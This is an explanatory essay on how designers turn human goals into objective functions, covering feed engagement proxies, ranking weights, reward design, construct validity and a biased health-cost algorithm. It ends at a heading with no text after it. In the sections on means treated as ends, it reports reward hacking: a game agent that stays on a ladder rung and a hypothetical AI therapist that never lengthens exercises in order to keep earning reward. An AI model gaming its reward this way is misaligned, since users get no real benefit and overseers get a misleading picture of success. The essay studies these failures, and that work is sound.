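# Objective functions and human goals: how designers choose what to optimise

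## What an objective function is

An objective function is a rule that gives each available option a number. A search process then tries to find the option with the largest or smallest number. Routing software for a delivery company, for example, measures the length of each possible route and looks for the shortest. AI training does the same on a far larger scale. The options are settings of a model's internal parameters, the number measures how badly the model predicts its training data, and the training process keeps adjusting the parameters to reduce it. The optimiser is whatever does the searching, which may be an algorithm, a training process or a team of people running experiments.

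Route length is a good objective for the delivery company because a short route is very nearly what it wants. Most human goals have no such measure. People who build social media feeds and AI assistants commonly say they want their products to be good for users, but nobody can measure that directly. Designers therefore have to choose a measurable quantity to stand in for the goal, and the optimiser maximises or minimises that quantity.

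Write X for the set of allowed options and f(x) for the number that the function gives to option x. The problem is then:

maximise f(x) over all x in X

Different fields have different names for f. Statisticians and machine-learning engineers usually minimise it and call it a loss or a cost. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a score, researchers maximise it and call it a reward. Economists call it utility. The choice between minimising and maximising is only a convention, because minimising a loss L is the same as maximising −L. But the names have different associations. An economist's utility function usually describes what somebody already prefers, while a designer has to write or train a reward function.

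### Three feeds

Suppose a company has three designs for a feed and somehow has both of these figures for the average user:

| Design | Daily use (minutes) | Value to the user (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 |
| B | 90 | 15 |
| C | 40 | 48 |

If f is minutes of use, B ranks first. If f is value to the user, A ranks first and B comes last, with a quarter of A's value. If f is value per minute, which combines the two measures, C ranks first, with 1.2 points a minute against 1 for A.

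The hard part is filling in the table. The minutes come from server logs, but the points are invented for this example. No product records them, and theories of well-being disagree about what they would consist of.

The goal is what people actually want from the system, whether or not anyone can measure it. The right-hand column shows these goals. A metric is a quantity that someone records, such as minutes of use. A proxy is a metric that an optimiser uses in place of a goal nobody can measure directly. If a company logs minutes only to plan its server capacity, they are a metric but not a proxy. They become a proxy once the company uses them to choose designs because it can't measure value directly.

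*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalises this split. A true reward function represents the designer's preferences over outcomes. The system maximises a proxy reward function that only approximates the true one, and the result is then scored with the true function. The paper is about disaster from extremely capable AI, but the same distinction applies to feeds. The company picks B for its proxy score of 90, and its users get an outcome with a true score of 15.

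The usual proxy in social media feeds is engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that a platform may care about advertising revenue, or about users who are happy and come back, but has no good way to trace those outcomes to the choice of one post at one moment. Engagement gives it feedback on every post. It is a proxy for the company's goals as well as the user's, so how good a proxy it is may depend on whose goals are being considered.

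### Constraints and terms

A constraint is a condition that every option must meet, however well it scores. It changes the set of options X but not the objective function f. If the company rules out any design that takes more than 75 minutes a day, B is excluded, and the company will pick A even if its objective is to maximise minutes.

The company could instead add the same concern to the objective as a penalty term, subtracting k points for every minute above 75. B then scores 90 − 15k. With k = 1, B scores 75 and still beats A's 60. A wins only if k exceeds 2. A high enough score elsewhere can offset a penalty but not a broken constraint.

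Real feeds contain both. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describes a pipeline in which moderation removes rule-breaking items before any scoring starts, so no number of predicted likes can bring them back. Platforms also demote posts, for instance because a model rates them as likely hate speech. A demoted post can still be shown, and if the demotion works as a penalty on its score, enough predicted engagement can still move it up the feed.

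Constraints also have a weakness, because a system still optimises its objective right up to the limit they set. *Better Feeds* quotes a 2018 note by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, reporting that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, wherever the company draws the line. Zuckerberg called this pattern natural. Moehring and colleagues disagree, arguing that ranking itself rewards creators for making such material. Under either explanation, a system that optimises for engagement will still favour content near the line after the line is moved.

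### When a function encodes a goal

A function encodes a goal if it ranks options by how well they serve that goal, so that f(x) is greater than f(y) exactly when x serves the goal better than y. Shi and Knox (2026) use this test in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, where they call a reward function human-aligned if it adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories. A trajectory is the full course of what a system does in one run.

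By this test the sizes of the numbers don't matter. The value points 60, 48 and 15 could just as well be 3, 2 and 1. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the grammatical form of a sentence, as distinct from its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two functions mean the same thing when they express the same preferences.

Agreement can also be partial, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure it. The method takes pairs of options that a person has ranked and counts how many the function ranks the same way (P) and how many it ranks the opposite way (Q). Without ties, the coefficient is (P − Q)/(P + Q). The coefficient ranges from −1, complete disagreement, to 1, complete agreement. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the full formula, which adjusts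 for ties.

For the three feeds, the goal's order is A, C, B and the order by minutes is B, A, C. They agree that A beats C and disagree on the two pairs that involve B, so the coefficient is (1 − 2)/3, or −1/3. Take B off the menu and it jumps to 1. Time spent was a perfect proxy until somebody designed B. Whether a function encodes a goal therefore depends on the options available as well as on the function, and optimisers are good at turning up new options. (This is one route to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.)

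A high rank correlation coefficient does not guarantee a good choice. If a function orders ten options perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first, it gets 36 of the 45 pairs right and scores 0.6. The optimiser still chooses the worst option because the function ranks it first.

### What a single number presupposes

For a short list of options whose results are certain, a function can encode a goal only if the goal is complete and transitive. Complete means that for every pair of options, one is better or they are equally good. Transitive means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Without transitivity, the goal could instead rank C above A, and then none of the three would be best.

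When outcomes are uncertain, the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose the company can launch either C or a redesign that is equally likely to turn out like A or like B. On the points in the table, the redesign averages 37.5, so C is better with 48. Raising A's score to 100 keeps the three designs in the same order, but the redesign then averages 57.5 and beats C.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when such numbers exist. Their theorem adds two conditions to completeness and transitivity:

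- Independence: if A is better than C, then a 90% chance of A with a 10% chance of an outage is better than a 90% chance of C with the same 10% chance of an outage.
- Continuity: if A is better than C and C is better than B, then some gamble between A and B is exactly as good as C.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) states that preferences can be expressed as the expected value of a single number if and only if they satisfy these four axioms. The numbers are then fixed except for the zero point and the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

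Human goals can fail these conditions. Someone may find that a feed of friends' news is neither better nor worse than one that teaches them history, but not equally good either, because a slight improvement to one wouldn't make it the better one. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward excludes goals of this kind, where options are incomparable or values share no common scale. A designer who still assigns each feed a number is making the comparison for the user.

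Continuity fails for a parent who would not accept even a tiny risk to a child's safety in return for any amount of entertainment. Such preferences are called lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters tie. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for decision problems with this structure. In practice, designers commonly approximate such preferences with a constraint.

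Adding up rewards over time also limits which goals a designer can express. A language learner wants the morning and evening sessions of a feed to be in the same language, French or Spanish, and doesn't mind which. Suppose each session earns a separate reward and the day's score is the sum. For French twice to score higher than French then Spanish, French must earn more than Spanish in the evening. But for Spanish twice to score higher than Spanish then French, Spanish must earn more than French in the evening, so no rewards can satisfy both conditions. Abel and Ho restate a more general theorem from 2021, which says that in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some division of strategies into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward depending only on the latest state can express. The learner's designer can avoid the problem by scoring the whole day at once, but this makes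 the optimisation harder.

### Weights as exchange rates

Most objectives in products combine several quantities, usually as a weighted sum, and the weights determine how much of one quantity makes up for a loss in another. The standard example is a feed's ranking formula, which multiplies the predicted probability of each user action by a weight, adds up the results and orders posts by the total.

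X, formerly Twitter, published details of its feed algorithm in August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the weights that month as roughly 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. One copied link therefore counts as much as 40 likes. A post with a 30% chance of a like and no chance of anything else scores 0.15, while a post with a 1% chance of a copied link scores 0.20 and ranks higher.

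Multiplying every weight by ten would not change the order of posts. As Shi and Knox note for reward functions of this form, only the direction of the set of weights matters, so X's five weights leave only four independent choices. Those choices are judgements about what each action is worth, and they can't be derived from data on how often people like or copy posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* observes that platforms adjust their weights frequently.

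### Four objectives in one product

A product has objectives at several levels, each with its own set of options, so the question "What does this feed optimise?" has at least four answers.

The training loss is the objective function for the model that predicts user actions. It assigns each possible setting of the model's parameters a number that measures prediction error. This number is often cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives a lower probability to what the user actually did. The loss doesn't measure the quality of the content, so a model can achieve a very low loss by accurately predicting clicks on rubbish.

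The ranking formula uses those predictions to score posts. In Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula of 2018, as Narayanan reconstructs it for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a trained model supplied the probabilities and staff set the weights by hand. Some systems combine these steps. Moehring and colleagues describe systems in which the platform assigns values to past behaviour and trains a neural network to predict a post's value directly, so the training data already contains the relative values of different behaviours.

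At the launch test, the company chooses between whole versions of the product. It runs an A/B test, which shows two versions to randomly chosen groups and compares their metrics, and releases the version that does better. These metrics often can't be calculated for a single post. University of Toronto's *Recommender System Objectives*, a set of course slides, gives an example from Gmail, the percentage of active users who visited on five or more days of the past week. The slides compare this approach to training a classifier on cross-entropy and then choosing its settings by accuracy.

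A team's targets determine which versions it builds. Moehring and colleagues write that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. They want platforms to disclose the metrics used to evaluate those teams separately from the ranking weights. This is sensible because a company can change either one without changing the other.

The levels can also have different objectives. Suppose the company with three feeds removes time spent from its ranking formula but still launches whichever version raises daily minutes. Its engineers try new weights, layouts and notifications, and keep the changes that add minutes. After enough launches, the company can arrive at design B even though time appears nowhere in the formula.

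## Turning a goal into something measurable

Suppose a video service wants to give its users a worthwhile evening's viewing. Before an optimiser can pursue that goal, designers have to define it more precisely, split it into parts and choose a measurable proxy for each part. They also have to weight the parts, decide how long after the evening to keep measuring, and add up the results across all users. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* describes the objective function as "the machine translation of a human goal". Each step can lose part of the original goal, and the optimiser cannot recover what is lost.

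### Ends and means

A product team listing what makes an evening worthwhile might include quick browsing, no buffering, finishing what one starts, enjoyment, company, something to remember and a reasonable bedtime. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney sorts such lists into fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake in the decision at hand, and means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve something else. To tell them apart, the team asks why each item matters and keeps asking until it reaches something that matters for its own sake. Quick browsing matters because it leaves more time for watching, which matters because people enjoy it. Finishing what one starts is a doubtful means, since a viewer who drops a dull film after 20 minutes has probably improved the evening. That leaves enjoyment, company, something to remember and a reasonable bedtime as the fundamental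 objectives.

Keeney's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, uses air pollution standards as an example. People who develop these standards have usually focused on the concentration of various pollutants, in parts per million. If they asked the people affected what they valued, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs. Concentration matters because of its effects on health and visibility, but it doesn't measure jobs.

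Where the questions stop depends on the decision. Keeney's 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking* points out that an end in one decision can be a means in another. A reasonable bedtime is an end for the video service, but for someone planning tomorrow's work it is a means of staying awake in meetings.

Designers leave out some objectives at this stage because they don't think of them. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports that people working without help often fail to name up to half of the objectives they later recognise as important, even when the decision has serious consequences for them. Splitting a goal into parts also ignores how the parts affect each other. For example, a mediocre film in good company can be more enjoyable than a better one watched alone. If designers score film and company separately and add the scores, the film's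 quality counts for the same amount regardless of the company.

### Finding something to measure

Shi and Knox turn Keeney's distinction between means and fundamental objectives into a procedure for writing reward functions. On a car journey, avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks are both means of minimising time, while driving safely and smoothly is a means of minimising collisions and passenger discomfort. The designer then gives each fundamental objective one or more measurable "outcome variables", such as the trip's duration in seconds or a passenger's satisfaction score. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). These are fairly loose measures of collisions, because braking hard to avoid a child also produces a high peak.

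The procedure includes remedies for three common problems:

- If an objective has no measurable proxy, the designer splits it again until the pieces do. No sensor detects "something to remember", but the service can ask the next day whether the viewer has talked about the film.
- If the proxy isn't observable during training, the designer substitutes something earlier in the causal chain. The time at which the television goes off can replace how the viewer feels in the morning.
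- If a system can game a proxy, raising it without serving the goal, the designer adds more proxies. The aim is a set that the system can raise all at once only by doing roughly what people wanted.

Using several proxies together helps prevent gaming only if they fail in different ways. Completed episodes, minutes watched and return visits may all rise when an episode ends on a cliffhanger, so using all three protects the viewer little better than using one.

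The list of variables usually ends up too long, so the designer next looks for the subset that is least burdensome to measure but still covers the whole list. To find it, the designer draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. A variable is covered if the designer measures it, or if it has direct causes and every one of them is covered. If bedtime depended only on when the film started and how long it was, measuring those two would cover bedtime. Shi and Knox show that finding the least burdensome cover is equivalent to a standard network problem, which computers solve quickly. The method reduces redundancy, but the designer has to know all the causes, and it would be easy to miss that bedtime also depends on whether the baby wakes up. Replacing an effect with its causes also means measuring the means instead of something closer to the end.

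Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, say a good measure should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Whether the viewer finished the film is unambiguous and understandable, and it is operational because the service can easily collect it. But it isn't direct, because finishing the film wasn't the goal, and it isn't comprehensive, because it leaves out company and sleep.

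### Construct validity

Social scientists have long dealt with this problem, because nobody can observe intelligence or socioeconomic status directly. They call the thing they want to measure a construct, and the procedure that produces a number for it an operationalisation. Construct validity is the degree to which the number captures the construct it is named for. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea to computing. It argues that many of the documented harms of automated systems result directly from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation.

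Jacobs and Wallach separate validity from reliability, which is whether repeated measurements agree when the construct hasn't changed. One New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness, based on students' test results, and 96 the following year. Teaching ability rarely changes that fast, so the score was probably measuring something else as well. A stable score can still be wrong, though. Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity to check, and the table applies them to the share of programmes a viewer finishes, used as a measure of worthwhile evenings.

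| Aspect | Question | Share of programmes finished |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the numbers look plausible? | Mostly, since people tend to abandon what they dislike |
| Content | Does it capture the whole construct and nothing else? | No, it omits company and sleep |
| Convergent | Does it agree with measures already known to be valid? | The team could compare it with careful interviews |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct by accident? | Probably, since short programmes are easier to finish |
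| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't include? | Do viewers recommend what they finish? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support substantial hypotheses about the construct? | If planned evenings are better than aimless ones, do they score higher? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Studios may make shorter programmes |

Validity is a matter of degree, and a measure can pass some of these checks for bad reasons. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool used in the US justice system to score defendants' risk of reoffending, which it defines as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools built on arrest records, but all of them miss crimes that led to no arrest. Likewise, the share of programmes finished may agree with minutes watched because both record people sitting in front of a screen.

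The same questions apply to AI assistants, whose developers often use one language model to grade another. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) examines this practice using Jacobs and Wallach's framework. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation.

### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

The best-documented case of a proxy going wrong in this way comes from American health care. Health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex conditions extra appointments and attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

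Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores, inputs and objective of one widely used tool. The tool used a year of insurance claims data, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital they studied automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

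Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, and compared the health of those who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

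The tool predicted costs well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost would necessarily understate Black patients' needs. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so to explain the gap the researchers point to other barriers, including transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and mistrust.

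To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. In the simulation, which measured need by the number of chronic conditions, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label, which is the quantity a model learns to predict. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile under each label:

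| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models find expensive and ill patients reasonably well, but the Black share of the group nearly doubles between the first and the last. An engineer comparing them on accuracy alone could easily have missed this. Cost was a defensible choice, since the programme was partly meant to save money and an industry review had judged ten leading tools by how well they predicted cost.

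Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each score band.

Chronic conditions are also a proxy for health needs. A condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it, so patients who struggle to see a doctor may look healthier than they are. A label based on chronic conditions may still understate these patients' needs, though probably by less than cost does.

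The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same problem. Obermeyer and colleagues report that Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients, after accounting for risk score. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with no other change to the model.

PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified Optum as the algorithm's seller and reported that the company was working with the researchers on a fix. The AI Incident Database lists a 2019 report that New York's financial and health regulators had written to UnitedHealth Group about the algorithm. In 2020 Congress asked a federal health agency to review the use of race and ethnicity in health care algorithms, according to *Awareness of Racial and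 Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*.

Researchers have since used the case to study bad labels more generally. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) looks at how the choice of predictors affects who gets selected when the label is flawed. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a tool that compares possible labels on a small sample of 1,024 patients, and reports that the tool can identify the least biased label.

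*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the original findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's replication answers the concern about using a single centre, but other companies' tools may still behave differently.

### Setting the weights

Suppose the team at the video service scores each option out of 10 on two measures, enjoyment on the night and how glad the viewer is the next day to have watched. Four episodes of a thriller score 8 and 4, and a film scores 6 and 7. With equal weights the film wins by 13 to 12, but if enjoyment counts double the thriller wins by 20 to 19. As with X's ranking formula, the team couldn't settle the choice of weights with better data, because it is a value judgement even when an engineer leaves both weights at 1.

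The weights also depend on the scale used for each measure. If the team switches the next-day question to a scale of 0 to 100 without adjusting the weights, the film scores higher, by 76 to 48. For the same reason, asking whether enjoyment matters more than sleep isn't much use, but a viewer can sensibly say whether they would give up an hour's sleep to raise enjoyment from 6 to 8.

Shi and Knox fit weights by asking questions of this more specific kind. Their procedure makes up pairs of outcomes and asks a person which is better, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. Let w be the weight on enjoyment and 1 − w the weight on next-day gladness. Preferring the film to the thriller means that

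6w + 7(1 − w) > 8w + 4(1 − w)

which simplifies to w < 0.6. The next question can then split the range between 0 and 0.6, and so on until the range is narrow enough. With more measures the geometry gets harder, but for a given precision the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of measures.

The answers never contradict each other, because the procedure never asks about anything that earlier answers have already settled. This is efficient, but it means the designer won't find out whether the person would have answered differently on another day. Shi and Knox prove results about the method, but they don't test it on people or say whose answers to use.

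### How long to keep measuring

If a service stops measuring when the viewer turns off the television, it gives a weight of zero to how glad the viewer is the next day, and the thriller scores higher, 8 to 6. Choosing a time horizon is therefore another way of setting weights.

The day on which the window starts can also distort the measurement. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British benefits system that measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid over one month from the date of the claim. Two monthly payments of £1,000, one on 30 March and the next on 29 April, could fall in the same window. The system then treated the claimant as earning £2,000 a month and paid too little benefit. Checking whether the result changed with the starting date would have exposed the error.

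Measuring outcomes over a longer period captures more of what people care about, but the results arrive later and are noisier. A month after someone watches a film, so much else has happened in their life that it is hard to tell what the film contributed. Designers therefore prefer to reward early signs of success.

### When a means earns its own reward

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can turn out. Their example has an agent moving between three states:

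- The common state pays 0. If the agent tries to move on, it succeeds at each step with a small probability ε.
- The instrumental goal pays −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- The terminal goal pays a large reward M, after which the agent goes back to the common state.

The designer wants the highest average reward per step. The best policy is always to move on, which earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. With M = 200 and ε = 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 199, or about 1.95 per step.

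Suppose the designer's proxy is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it gives M/20, or 10, for making progress. Under the proxy, a full round yields 210, or about 2.06 a step, while staying at the instrumental goal yields 10 a step. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore go there and stay, and its true reward will be −1 at every step, the worst possible average.

Staying is the best policy under the proxy whenever the reward for the instrumental goal exceeds εM/(1 + ε). Here that threshold is 1.98, less than 1% of the reward for the terminal goal, so a reward well below 10 is enough. The threshold falls as the common state becomes harder to leave.

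The general theorem uses the distinction between a state's reward and its value, which is the reward an agent can expect from that state onwards, relative to the long-run average. The instrumental goal has a high value despite its low reward because the terminal goal comes next. Suppose a proxy gives weight β to value and 1 − β to reward. However small β is, the best policy under the proxy earns an average true reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. Such mixing can happen unintentionally, since people often choose things for what they lead to, and a system that learns rewards from their choices may treat those things as ends.

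The example is so sensitive because the agent can't visit the most rewarding state often, and it can spend as long as it likes in a state that is useful but unrewarding in itself. An evening's viewing is somewhat similar. A memorable film takes two hours and doesn't come along every night, while trailers are always available. If the service gives a little credit for each trailer watched, because trailers help people find good films, an optimiser might fill the evening with trailers.

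Marklund and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2018 experiment, in which an agent played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a learned reward function. To complete the level, the agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key. It earned reward for reaching the top of the ladder, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The researchers also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist earns the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise and never making it longer.

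The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of mixing is probably too strict to hold exactly in real systems. Rewarding progress isn't always harmful. They cite a 1999 method by Andrew Ng and colleagues that does this without changing which policies are preferred. It adds reward when the agent gains ground and subtracts reward when it loses ground, so going round in circles brings no extra reward.

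### Adding up over people

Even if the service could score every viewer's evening accurately, it would still have to combine millions of scores into one objective function. Suppose one version of the recommender gives three viewers evenings worth 9, 9 and 0, and another gives them 5, 5 and 5. The first version has the higher average, 6 against 5, but a designer who wanted to maximise the lowest score would choose the second. If the service averages over hours watched instead of people, someone who watches for six hours a night counts six times as much as someone who watches for one. Averaging also treats one person's 5 as worth the same as another's, which viewing data can't establish.

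Comparing groups raises similar problems, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. Critics found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants. Its maker replied that Black and White defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend. Both statements can be true, as a made-up example shows:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
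| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Rated high risk but don't reoffend | 20 | 8 |

In both groups, 60% of the people with a high-risk rating reoffend, so the rating means the same thing in each. But among people who don't reoffend, the tool wrongly flags 20 of 50 (40%) in Group 1 and 8 of 80 (10%) in Group 2. Researchers have proved that a system like COMPAS can't satisfy both standards when the groups' underlying rates of reoffending differ. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides disagree about what fairness is, which is a question of values, and that arguing about it in mathematical terms hides the choice from the people it affects most.

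The sum can also leave people out. Partnership on AI gives the example of ride-hailing services, which may cause traffic jams for people who never use them. Similarly, the video service may disturb someone trying to sleep in the next room.

The same essay discusses who gets to choose the metric. When Facebook adopted "meaningful social interactions" as a proxy for well-being, it surveyed users about which interactions they found meaningful and used their answers to train its model. It didn't consult them on whether to pursue well-being, or on whether meaningful interactions were a good proxy for it. The essay argues that participation by the people affected matters most when choosing a well-being metric, but acknowledges that there is no obvious way to ask a billion users what to optimise for.

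## Inferring what people want from clicks, watch time and ratings

A platform's servers record each click, pause and return visit, and its designers treat these records as evidence of what people want. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences", and those that people report when asked "stated preferences". Feeds rely mostly on revealed preferences. AI assistants learn partly from ratings, which are a bit of both. Pressing a thumbs-up button states a preference, but people often press it as quickly as they would click on a video.

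### The argument for engagement

The case for maximising engagement runs as follows:

1. People choose what they value.
2. The platform records what they choose.
3. So the feed that produces the most recorded choices gives people the most value.

This is a sensible starting point. Someone who picks a documentary over a thriller probably did want the documentary. But each step can fail.

People sometimes choose things they don't value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl. The guest may love them, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl somewhere else. Refilling the bowl would be safer if it had held salad, so the right conclusion depends on what the guest ate as well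 as how much.

The platform's records also include behaviour that is barely a choice. In April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, one of which was lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A user might linger out of interest or disgust, or because the phone rang. Users click on a headline before they read the article, so a click shows only what they expected from it. The logs also cover only the posts that the feed offered, so they don't show what the user would have picked from a different selection, or what they would have done instead of using the platform.

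Finally, counting people's choices doesn't measure how much they value what they chose. Someone who watches another video instead of stopping has shown, at most, that the video seemed better than stopping, perhaps only slightly. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The series produces more watch time and less value, even for a viewer with perfect self-control.

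Defenders of engagement reply that asking people what they want is worse. Watching a documentary takes an hour, while saying in a survey that one likes documentaries takes almost no effort, so economists often dismiss such answers as cheap talk. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) summarises the conventional view in economics that stated preferences may not predict behaviour and that people may shade their answers to suit whoever is asking. Surveys also produce far less data than logs do. Return visits look like especially good evidence, because a user who comes back the next day has had time to reconsider. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) quotes a spokesperson for OpenAI, the maker of the AI assistant ChatGPT, who said the company watches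 whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

Defenders of behavioural data are right that people can easily say they value something. But spending time or money on it shows only that something moved them to do so, and people spend money on cigarettes too. An hour of viewing is strong evidence that a video held someone's attention for an hour. Whether it is also evidence of value depends on how often what holds people's attention differs from what they value, and collecting more viewing data won't show that.

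### Two selves sharing one user

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of a user who may pay attention to things they don't value. The user has a reflective self, which decides whether to open the app and knows what usually happens next, and an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. They assume that the platform's sole aim is to make users happy, but that it can see only how long they stay.

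The user goes through the feed one item at a time. While the reflective self is interested, it gets an average of v points from each item, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. The user also gives up W points per item, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing. Each item has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, and if it does, the user goes on to the next item whatever the reflective self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.

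A session therefore has two parts. The reflective self stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items, each worth v − W after costs. The user then remains only as long as the impulsive self is hooked, which lasts for an average of p/(1 − p) further items. These bring no benefit and still cost W each. Adding the two parts gives:

expected items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

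If the expected value is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that the reflective self wants five items on average. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish. In the third column, quality stays the same. In the last column, quality rises with moreishness, so each item is worth 3 + p.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value, same quality | Value, quality rises with p |
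|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 | 5.5 |

With quality fixed, sessions become nearly three times as long while their value to the user falls by 90%. The value reaches zero when p is about 0.91 and sessions average 15 items. Beyond that point, the user quits and engagement drops to zero. A product team tracking session length would see it rise with each launch until the most engaged users deleted their accounts. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content with the highest engagement always gives the user zero value.

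The last column shows why the platform shouldn't remove everything moreish. Up to a p of about 0.55, better content more than makes up for the extra time, so engagement and value rise together, but they diverge at higher values of p.

The platform can't tell from session length which situation it is in. From a baseline of no moreishness and five items per session, it could lengthen sessions to nine items by holding the reflective self's interest for longer (raising q to 8/9), which would raise the user's value from 10 to 18. It could also reach nine items by raising moreishness (p) to 0.8, which would cut the value to 6. An A/B test that measured session length would score the two changes as equally good.

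Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result if none of the available content strongly tempts them to keep consuming more and all of it has roughly the same value. A music-theory course might come close to meeting these conditions, but a feed that mixes friends' news, jokes and political arguments probably doesn't.

A small survey can help the platform find out, which partly answers the complaint that surveys yield too little data to optimise for. The platform could ask users how long they meant to stay. In the example with p = 0.8, they would say five items, while the logs would show nine. It could also ask how satisfied they were with each session. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The platform shouldn't make reducing regretted time its new objective, though, because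 regretted time is also zero for a user who never opens the app.

The model assumes that the reflective self is right about what is good for the user, which is a debatable moral judgement. Someone who watches silly videos after a hard day may be spending the evening well, even if they would be embarrassed to admit it in a survey. The model also doesn't estimate p for any real feed, so it shows that engagement can mislead, but not how often.

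### What Twitter's users said about its ranking

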